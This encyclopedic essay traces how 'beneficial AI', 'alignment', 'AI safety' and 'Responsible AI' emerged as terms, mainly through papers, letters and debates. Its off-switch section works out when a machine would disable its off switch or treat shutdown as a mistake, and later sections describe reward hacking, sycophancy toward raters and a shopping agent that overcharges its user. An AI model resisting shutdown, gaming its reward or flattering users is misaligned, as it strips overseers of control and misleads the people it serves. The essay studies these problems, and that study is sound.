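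In another piece for Edge, the website that published Lanier's essay, Russell criticised AI researchers for taking the utility function as given, as economics and operations research also do. When the machine does something stupid, they say its decisions were great and only the function was wrong. Russell asked why that is not the machine's fault, since people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as what is true. He suggested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour. A domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning can learn when coffee is wanted without adopting the goal of having coffee itself.

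Russell did not expect this to be easy, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values vary by region. But he thought machines could learn from the plentiful evidence in what people have written and filmed, and that companies had good commercial reasons to solve the problem before selling household robots. As a safeguard, he proposed that machines be risk-averse and start with very broad uncertainty about human values, which ought to lead them to consult people at length before doing anything serious.

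### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Russell could soon put the case to his colleagues in person. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, brought roughly 70 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. The event's title, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", did not mention safety or risk. The organisers included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. They kept journalists out and allowed nobody to repeat a talk without the speaker's permission.

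The sessions covered economics, the route to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. In the session on the intelligence explosion, the organisers asked whether "friendly AI" was possible or feasible. Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about smiling faces years earlier, also came to San Juan, as did Wendell Wallach, who worked on machine ethics.

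An open letter followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It is mild in tone and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The letter says that AI researchers have mostly worked on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommends more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

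More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and the total later passed 8,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks lay behind much of the recent progress, all signed. So did Stephen Hawking, Musk, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, recalls that few AI researchers were worried about safety when the year began and that this "changed quickly". Conn was writing for the institute that organised the letter, but such a list of signatories was certainly new.

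The letter came with a longer document on what to study, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It calls AI beneficial if it is good for society, and robust if "the benefits are guaranteed". Its short-term list begins with economics: which jobs machines will take and in what order, what happens to inequality, and whether GDP is still a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. Law comes next. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved. The list also includes autonomous weapons and privacy. Machine ethics, which had been a field of its own, gets one short paragraph about how a car should weigh a small risk of injury against a large material cost.

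The computer science falls under four headings, which Russell and his co-authors use again for the long term.

| Heading | The engineer's question | Short-term work | Long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving anything about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Finding specifications that have unwanted results | Having machines learn values that nobody can write out in full |
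| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Defending AI systems against cyberattack | Building containers for systems that may themselves misbehave |
| Control | I built it wrong, so can I fix it? | Handing a car back to its driver safely | Designing systems that do not resist being switched off |

Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The program meets its specification, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor. People can see this fault without believing in superintelligence, and a much more capable machine could have the same one.

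Russell and colleagues justify their long-term list by comparing the research to insurance, a reason that doubters could accept. A homeowner pays a modest premium although the house will probably never burn down. Similarly, a modest research budget makes sense if the chance of machines surpassing people at most mental tasks is not negligible. They also quote a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which in 2009 reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on unexpected behaviour in complex systems. The insurance argument supports a small budget well, but it doesn't establish how large the budget should become.

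On 15 January Musk promised $10 million for such research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He also wanted to keep AI "beneficial for humanity", and evidently saw no need to choose between "safety" and "beneficial". CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical research. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the institute chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". The institute set aside another $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run.

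### What the signatories agreed on

Everyone wanted AI to be "robust and beneficial", but the phrase left open what might prevent it. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped to organise the meeting and draft the research document, told a reporter that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses his account to attack newspapers that had presented the letter as a warning of doom. Selman said the letter was meant to calm such fears and direct attention to nearer problems. The article gives the example of a mortgage company's program that breaks the law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. After Musk announced his donation and spoke of scenarios from which civilisation does not recover, Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed the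 institute's interest in superintelligence, or perhaps Musk's panic.

Thomas Dietterich, the president of the AAAI, also signed. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reports that in March Dietterich welcomed Musk's money but named mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks as the realistic dangers. Later that year, in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, argued that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits on algorithms for learning and reasoning. They judged the risk of losing control to be very small and far off, though still worth studying, and urged their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks. One was that a machine might take an instruction too literally. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, for example,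 might drive at 125 miles an hour. They wanted machines that can work out what people intend and when to stop and ask.

That remedy is close to Russell's, so the agreement had some substance. People who doubted the risk and people who worried about it could both work on machines that ask before acting, and could apply to the same fund. The breadth of the research priorities also attracted other allies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* welcomed the letter because those priorities included autonomous weapons. But the signatories had not agreed on how urgent any of this work was, or what to give up for it.

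The disagreement became public in 2016, between two of the signatories. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of those who answered chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself and was still worried. They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore catastrophic climate change.

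Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey by Bostrom of the most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or catastrophic for humanity. This is better evidence that researchers were concerned than Etzioni's dates are that they were not. But the figure combines two answers, and someone who expects a bad outcome on balance may be thinking of unemployment rather than extinction.

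The institute named its next conference Beneficial AI and held it at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The participants drew up 23 principles. The first is that AI research should aim to create beneficial intelligence instead of "undirected intelligence", which is roughly what Russell had asked for in 2014. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes some of the others. Under these, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since there is no consensus. Developers should create superintelligence only for "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all of humanity, not for one state or organisation.

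The principle about upper limits is based on the lack of consensus, so researchers who disagree can both accept it. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist can accept it as long as he does not base his plans on that doubt. The principle about superintelligence is even easier for him to accept, since it applies only if superintelligence is developed. Neither principle is binding, and nobody is assigned under the Asilomar principles to judge whether a laboratory has followed them.

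### Provably beneficial machines and the off switch

Russell meanwhile tried to give the slogan a mathematical form. He called his aim "provably beneficial" AI, and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he set out three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty differs from the older design, in which the programmer writes down an objective and the machine treats it as final.

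Russell and colleagues had spelled out the limits of this kind of proof in 2015. It shows only that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the machine's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be the wrong ones, as with the vacuum cleaner. Mathematicians cannot check whether the requirements are beneficial, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" that is separate from the requirements themselves.

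*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) contains the programme's best-known theorem. It models a machine that can take an action with some value U to a human. The human knows U, while the machine aims for a high U but can only estimate it. The machine can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and let the human either allow the action or press the switch.

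Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a human who is always right | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who is wrong a quarter of the time | 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.25 × (−20) | 2.5 |

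With a fully informed human, deferring is best because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The machine gains 8 compared with going ahead and 6 compared with switching itself off. It needs no rule about obedience, because its goal is the same as the human's and the human has better information. If the switch were pressed at random, a press would carry no information about the action and the advantage would disappear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

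A human who errs a quarter of the time sometimes blocks the good action and sometimes lets the bad one through. Deferring is then worth only 2.5, but that still beats 0. If the human errs with probability e, the value is

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e,

which reaches zero when e is 3/7, or about 43%. Beyond that point the machine does better to switch itself off.

A constant error rate is harsh, because most people take more care when more is at stake. In the paper, the probability that the human allows the action is

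1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. With β = 10, the human wrongly blocks the good action about 27% of the time and wrongly allows the very bad one only about 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4.

Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10. Going ahead gives 10, and deferring to a perfect human also gives 10, so the machine gains nothing by deferring. If the human errs a quarter of the time, deferring gives 7.5, so the machine does better by disabling the switch.

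This result doesn't require complete certainty. If the machine puts the chance of +10 at 95% and the chance of −20 at 5%, going ahead is worth 8.5. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.5, but deferring to the human who errs a quarter of the time is worth only about 6.9. A machine that keeps learning about human preferences may therefore start out deferring to this person and later stop, even though the person hasn't changed.

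Russell and his co-authors accept this and think it is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's judgment about what to do is better than the toddler's. The example is persuasive because the car's confidence is justified, but an engineer wants an off switch mainly for a machine that is confident and wrong.

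*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this its main objection. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general theory from which the off-switch game comes. Carey describes cases in which programmers wrongly specify the range of goals that the machine considers possible, which removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, they might leave out the possibility that the action is worth −20. The machine is then certain that the action is worth +10, and it treats the human's reach for the switch as a mistake. The theorem therefore fails in the situation the switch was built for. Carey would prefer a machine that still shuts down when its designers have got most things wrong, provided that one small, thoroughly checked module is right.

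Russell's best answer is the safeguard from his piece for Edge. If designers start the machine with very broad uncertainty, so that it never rules out any value people might plausibly have, they are much less likely to leave out the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that even a machine with exactly the right values may lack some crucial fact that the human knows, which gives it another reason to listen. Broad uncertainty helps, but a machine with the wrong theory of how behaviour reveals preferences can still misread the evidence, and more observation may make it confidently wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, also warns that too much uncertainty makes a system perform badly. Carey's demand for a guarantee that survives serious design errors remains unmet.

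Other papers examine the off-switch game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first tells the machine some preferences, and the machine estimates the rest from these. If the human can err, the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty alone is not enough, as the machine that was 95% sure shows. A related paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), includes the complaint that in the original game the machine never learns anybody's preferences and the human simply decides for it.

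### Who decides what is beneficial

The word spread quickly from conferences to companies. Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015 with Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the letter as a Google researcher. Its founders announced that they would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's 2018 charter gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and omitted the phrase about financial return. A year later OpenAI set up a profit-making arm. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, includes the long-term benefit of humanity in its corporate purpose.

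OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It does not define benefit, though it rules out some things, such as uses of AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. OpenAI also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies. Hibbard's point about owners choosing the values therefore applies to mission statements too.

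Automatic translation, an example in Lanier's essay, shows why the definition matters. It works because companies collect fresh examples every day from millions of human translators, who get nothing for them and whose earnings are falling. Lanier loves the result, and most people who have used it to read a foreign memo would agree. The public's gains may well be larger than the translators' losses. Even so, a translator and a company that counts only the total could honestly disagree about whether the service is beneficial.

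Under Russell's approach, people instead define the benefit through their own preferences, and the machine works out what those are. This takes the decision away from the company's executives, at least in theory. But preferences conflict, as those of translators and their former customers do, so somebody still has to decide how much each person's wishes count. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a machine inferring values from behaviour treats what people do as the standard for what it ought to do. Russell's machine is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but its design assumes that the person has one. The paper still ranks his framework above designs with a fixed target, because his leaves room for correction.

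The signatories of the 2015 letter mostly pictured experts making these choices. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran the Cambridge centre, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the public also needed representation in the decisions, though he did not say how. Russell's demands have grown since then. In October 2025 he signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Fortune (2025) lists Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who all signed the 2015 letter, among the call's other signatories. The ban would apply to one kind of system, so it differs from the regulation of basic research that Russell dismissed in 2014. But he then expected the profession to change its own aim, and a ban needs somebody outside the profession to enforce it.

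## AI alignment and AI safety: naming a technical research problem

Between 23 October and 20 November 2014, MIRI's staff replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in their drafts. On 23 December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

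Soares and Fallenstein divide the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. They found the most research they could start on in reliability. One of their examples is a program that used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting design used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. It passed its test for a reason its builders had not considered, and it would have failed in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing is not enough for a very capable system, and that theory has to come before practice. They admit that in engineering, practice has often come first.

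The agenda may also explain why MIRI spoke of "alignment" rather than "value alignment", the phrase Stuart Russell was using. Only one of the three challenges concerns what the machine should value. The other two cover bad reasoning and resistance to correction, which are possible even in a machine with perfectly chosen values.

### Who said it first

The term "value alignment" was at least twelve years old by then. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf when their interests differ from yours. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to the best price. Shapiro and Shachter add that a person and a program don't see a task in the same terms, because the program can perceive and do only a few things. They prove that one can still always create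 the conditions for trust between them. The paper appeared at AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* symposium alongside one on safe reinforcement learning, so AI researchers were already using both "safe" and "alignment". Few people cited Shapiro and Shachter's paper, and no known document connects it to Russell or MIRI.

Participants generally recall that MIRI's staff took the word "alignment" from Russell, who wrote of the "value alignment problem" in his reply to Lanier, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). The dates neither confirm nor rule this out. Catalogues date the reply to 14 November, but that appears to be the date of the whole Edge discussion, and Russell's contribution came later than the others. MIRI may therefore have changed its drafts before he published. Even then, the recollections could be right if he had suggested the word privately.

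The term's later spread is easier to follow. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) brought Russell's argument to Cambridge on 8 December. In March 2015, *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015) put the phrase "reliably aligned with human interests" on the Future of Life Institute's website. In 2016 Russell received over $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute listed value alignment among its main objectives. In his other piece for Edge, Russell applied the phrase to household robots and self-driving cars as well as to dangerous machines. He never settled on the term, though, and the subtitle of his 2019 book refers to "the Problem of Control".

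### From control to alignment

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "the control problem" for the task of keeping a superintelligent machine from acting against its makers' interests. Engineers might solve it by shaping the machine's goals or by limiting what it can do, for instance by keeping it in a sealed computer.

Paul Christiano, who became one of the field's most influential researchers, at first followed Bostrom and wrote about "AI control". Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, says he changed to "alignment" after some people expressed concern about the older term. He later recalled that this happened in 2017, after an email exchange with people at MIRI. He noted a small difference in meaning, in that the control problem is about coping with a machine whose preferences may differ from its operator's, while alignment means avoiding the difference. Keeping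 the machine on a sealed computer is therefore a form of control, but it does not bring the machine's preferences closer to the operator's.

Christiano defined "alignment" more narrowly than most people had. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Suppose H sends A to the shop, and A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it was trying to get what H wanted. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. By the same reasoning, an aligned AI can overlook a harmful side effect or build an unaligned successor by accident.

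Some readers objected that people at MIRI already used "alignment" much more broadly than Christiano did. Yudkowsky's wiki, Arbital, defined it as the whole topic of developing advanced machine intelligences so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". An AI with the best intentions might give people new powers faster than their moral judgment could develop, or might sincerely persuade them of a false philosophical argument. Christiano's definition counts these as failures of competence, and the readers feared that researchers would leave them for others to solve.

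Christiano replied that the broader definition includes too much. Machines that predict the world better also produce better outcomes, so work on prediction would count as alignment, and the word would no longer distinguish making a machine well-intentioned from making it capable. He conceded that he should not have defended his definition by calling the excluded problems less urgent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called his narrow sense "intent alignment", which avoids most of the confusion. But his undated funding note *AI alignment topics* defines AI alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is close to the sense he rejected.

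Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened that July. Some participants say the term caught on in those months. Others remember "AI safety" as the usual name until about 2021. Wikipedia's editors changed a heading from "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, six months before Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* came out. These dates are compatible if specialists adopted the word a few years before everyone around them did.

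### "AI safety" and the cleaning robot

From 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that machine ethics was the wrong approach and proposed a science of "safety engineering" for AI. He wanted systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. The term was respectable in engineering, but he applied it to machines that were still very far off, and it gave people who trained neural networks little to work on.

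*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave them something. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Christiano was one of them. They limit the subject to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and explain five problems with the example of a robot that cleans an office:

- The robot causes a negative side effect if it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
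- It engages in reward hacking if its makers reward it for seeing no mess and it switches off its own camera.
- It needs scalable oversight because its makers cannot check every decision, such as whether a stray phone belongs in the bin along with the sweet wrappers.
- It fails at safe exploration if, while trying out ways to mop, it pushes a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- It lacks robustness to distributional shift if it learned to clean on a factory floor and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

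A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising any change to the room, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but a robot that suddenly stands still while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, using a measure from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. This penalty might also lead the robot to break the vase at once, to remove the option of breaking it later.

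Distributional shift shows how a safety problem could become ordinary statistics. Suppose that 1% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser are noisy, but half of those it meets in use are. If noise is all that has changed, engineers can estimate its real performance by giving each training recording the weight

share in use / share in training.

A noisy recording then counts 0.50 / 0.01 = 50 times, and a quiet one 0.50 / 0.99, or about 0.5 times. In a set of 10,000 recordings, the 100 noisy ones carry half the total weight, so the estimate is unreliable. If the set contains no noisy recordings, the method cannot help. For this case, Amodei and colleagues propose an experiment that a graduate student could start within a week, which is to train a recogniser to predict when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech.

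"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that public discussions often call the work of reducing accidents "AI safety", but it separates the term from the extreme scenarios that had made it famous. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to imprecise speculation. It places MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community" that works at a more philosophical level. It lists privacy, fairness and the deliberate misuse of AI separately, as related problems that it supports work on but does not count as accidents.

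*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, made safety a subject that machine-learning researchers could work on without holding any view about superintelligence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, calls it a "landmark paper". Amodei and colleagues expected the same research to help with both small and large risks. This was plausible, but their examples could not establish it, because a robot that switches off its camera is easy to catch and a system clever enough to hide what it is doing might not be. Later researchers extended the term "AI safety" beyond accidents. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) included monitoring and effects on society at large, and people still dispute how much the term should cover.

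### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

Meanwhile, the use of the term "alignment" was shifting from superintelligence to the programs people use every day. A Stanford course on reinforcement learning now teaches several meanings of the term. In *Value Alignment*, Hu (2026) asks whether an AI agent should do what its user intends, what the user prefers or what is in the user's best interest, and points out that all three leave out everyone except the user. Another possibility is that the agent should do what is morally right.

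The choice matters even for a routine request. Suppose a landlord tells an assistant, "Get the tenant in flat 3 to agree to a higher rent by Friday." The flat costs £1,000 a month, and the landlord has an extra £50 in mind.

| The assistant follows | What it does | Where this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Sends whatever letter will get a signature by Friday, even one that invents a legal duty to pay | The words omit what the landlord took for granted |
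| Intentions | Asks honestly for £50 more | The landlord's plan may be a bad one |
| Preferences | Warns the landlord that the rise may cost more than it brings in | The assistant may misjudge what the landlord cares about |
| Values | Also considers what the rise would do to the tenant | People disagree about what is fair |

The warning depends on how likely the tenant is to leave. Over a year the rise brings in £600, but if the tenant moves out and the flat stands empty for two months, the landlord loses £2,000. If p is the chance that the tenant leaves, and nothing else matters, the rise pays only when

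600(1 − p) > 2,000p,

that is, when p is below about 23%. A landlord who dislikes the tenant might want the rise anyway. An assistant that aims at preferences has to know this, whereas one that aims at intentions can simply write the letter.

"Values" is the vaguest of the four words. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, reports that AI researchers, when pressed, typically said they meant "the user's values", which economists would call preferences. Russell had written about the values of the human race, a much broader target for alignment, and on one of his lecture slides he predicted "moral philosophy as a major industry".

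In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, a critic objected that no single system of values suits all peoples. Russell answered that nobody he knew in the field proposed to install one. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) likewise asks researchers to give up fixed and singular conceptions of values. It proposes multi-agent systems whose agents can reason about one another's values when those values conflict.

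### Alignment as a feature of products

Companies needed a target that they could measure, and found one in people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. It then produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts the rankings. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

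1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

so if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Finally the company trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This large practical success changed what "aligned" meant. A company could now call a model aligned because it had received a certain kind of training, regardless of the model's goals.

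A high score shows only that raters liked an answer, and a model can please them by agreeing with their mistakes. Hu uses this habit, known as sycophancy, to show that what users prefer can differ from what is good for them. Sycophancy is also a case of the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described, since the model raises its score by flattering raters, much as the system in their example could by disabling its camera.

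Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, complain that people now confuse safety with alignment, a set of techniques used at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They want guarantees, and they doubt that techniques aimed at human values can provide them, because people disagree about values and a machine that keeps improving will get better at escaping constraints. They hope instead to build machines that can follow the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that any agent who reasons consistently must respect the freedom and well-being of others. Their criticism of the word is fair, but their remedy works only if Gewirth was right, and many philosophers think he was wrong. The remedy also resembles the assumption Yudkowsky gave up in 2000, that a clever enough machine would discover morality for itself.

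### Names for the risk of extinction

Once "safety" had come to include cleaning robots and "alignment" to include making chatbots polite, people who worried about extinction had no term specific to that concern. The 2020 survey *ARCHES* used "existential safety", which specifies the harm. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could align systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders left. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, named his next company Safe Superintelligence. Gwern's *'AI safety' tag*, an online bibliography, lists a paper from the same year that uses the pun "Super(ficial)-Alignment".

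"Notkilleveryoneism" began as a joke among people whose views were close to Yudkowsky's, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses it regularly. It has the advantage that no company would use it to advertise a chatbot, but for the same reason nobody is likely to use it in a grant application.

In 2025 and 2026 the choice of term depends largely on the setting. Academic computer scientists use "alignment" freely. Language Log's *Alignment* quotes the call for a special track on the subject at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The track covers modelling diverse human preferences as well as understanding risks. People concerned with extinction often say "AI safety" among themselves and add "existential" when outsiders might misunderstand. Some engineers say they do alignment, not safety, meaning that their work is practical and unrelated to extinction, though a few years earlier they might have used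 the two terms the other way round.

### Aligned with whom?

The best argument for the term "alignment" is that it separates a machine's goals from its abilities. If a hospital's scheduling program cancels the wrong operations, the hospital needs to know whether the program lacked information or had the wrong goal. Better data would fix the first problem, but it would only help a program with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. "Safe" and "beneficial" don't make this distinction because they describe results.

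The distinction is clearer than the terms used to draw it. Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", because nobody knows exactly what it means for a program to try to do something. Knowing what engineers trained it to do doesn't settle the question, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people are not trying to have as many children as possible. He thinks "what H wants" is even harder to define precisely.

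His definition at least names an operator. People who say that a model "is aligned" usually leave the operator out, which makes the sentence as incomplete as saying that a house "is near". *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of why this matters. A user asks a shopping agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction and served its company faithfully, but the user has lost $25 and may never find out. A human agent who did this would have broken a legal duty of loyalty.

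In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) would therefore replace the question of whether a system is aligned with whether it is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. For the shopping agent, the answer differs between the company and the customer. This also makes alignment a question of governance, which engineers cannot settle by improving the agent.

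Other critics think the word "alignment" assumes too much about the future. Belshaw, in *AIs and alignment with human values*, recommends an article by Jessica Dai, who argues that fears about AGI rest on the assumption that people will choose to hand their decisions to machines and connect those machines to things like the power grid. Russell's point to Lanier about the reach of the internet is a partial answer. Borretti (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, describes a plan that many people in AI share: solve alignment, build a superintelligence, and let it take over the world for everyone's benefit. Borretti objects that talk of alignment keeps people from asking who should rule.

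That is a good objection to the plan, but not every definition of alignment implies the plan. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith does not require a solution to give machines perfect motives, or to make it safe to build ever more powerful ones. He also allows for giving up some of AI's benefits for safety. People could solve the problem in his sense and still refuse to let a superintelligence govern them.

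## Responsible AI: people and organisations must answer for AI's effects

A machine can be friendly or aligned, but holding it responsible achieves very little, so people who speak of Responsible AI want those who build, buy and use AI to answer for what it does. If a hospital's scheduling program cancels the wrong operations, the program cannot apologise to the patients or compensate them, but the hospital can, and the manager who bought the program can lose his job.

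Students on one University of Edinburgh course learn that accountability needs an actor who must explain what happened, a forum that can ask questions, and possible consequences for the actor. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a town meeting. Much of the argument about Responsible AI concerns the forum, because a company can easily explain itself to a committee it appointed.

### From science policy to AI

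The word "responsible" came to AI largely from European science policy. In the early 2010s, after public disputes over genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, research funders wanted scientists to think about the effects of a technology while they could still change it. They called this responsible research and innovation. *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) describes four parts: researchers anticipate what their work might lead to, question their own assumptions (reflexivity), involve the people it may affect (inclusion), and change course in response to what they learn (responsiveness).

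The approach had an early trial in climate research. A British team planned to spray a little water from a balloon one kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day spread particles to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The water was harmless, so an ordinary safety review would probably have approved the test. But the research council asked a panel to consider what the work could lead to, and the panel wanted the team to consult the public and critics more first. The team cancelled the test in 2012, after a dispute over a patent application added to its difficulties.

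In *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues admit that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity", although several of them had helped to develop the idea. Funders still made it a requirement. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024), a study of trust in medical AI, describes how publicly funded researchers increasingly have to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Some use packs of prompt cards, and the designers of one pack warn that going through the cards does not amount to responsible innovation.

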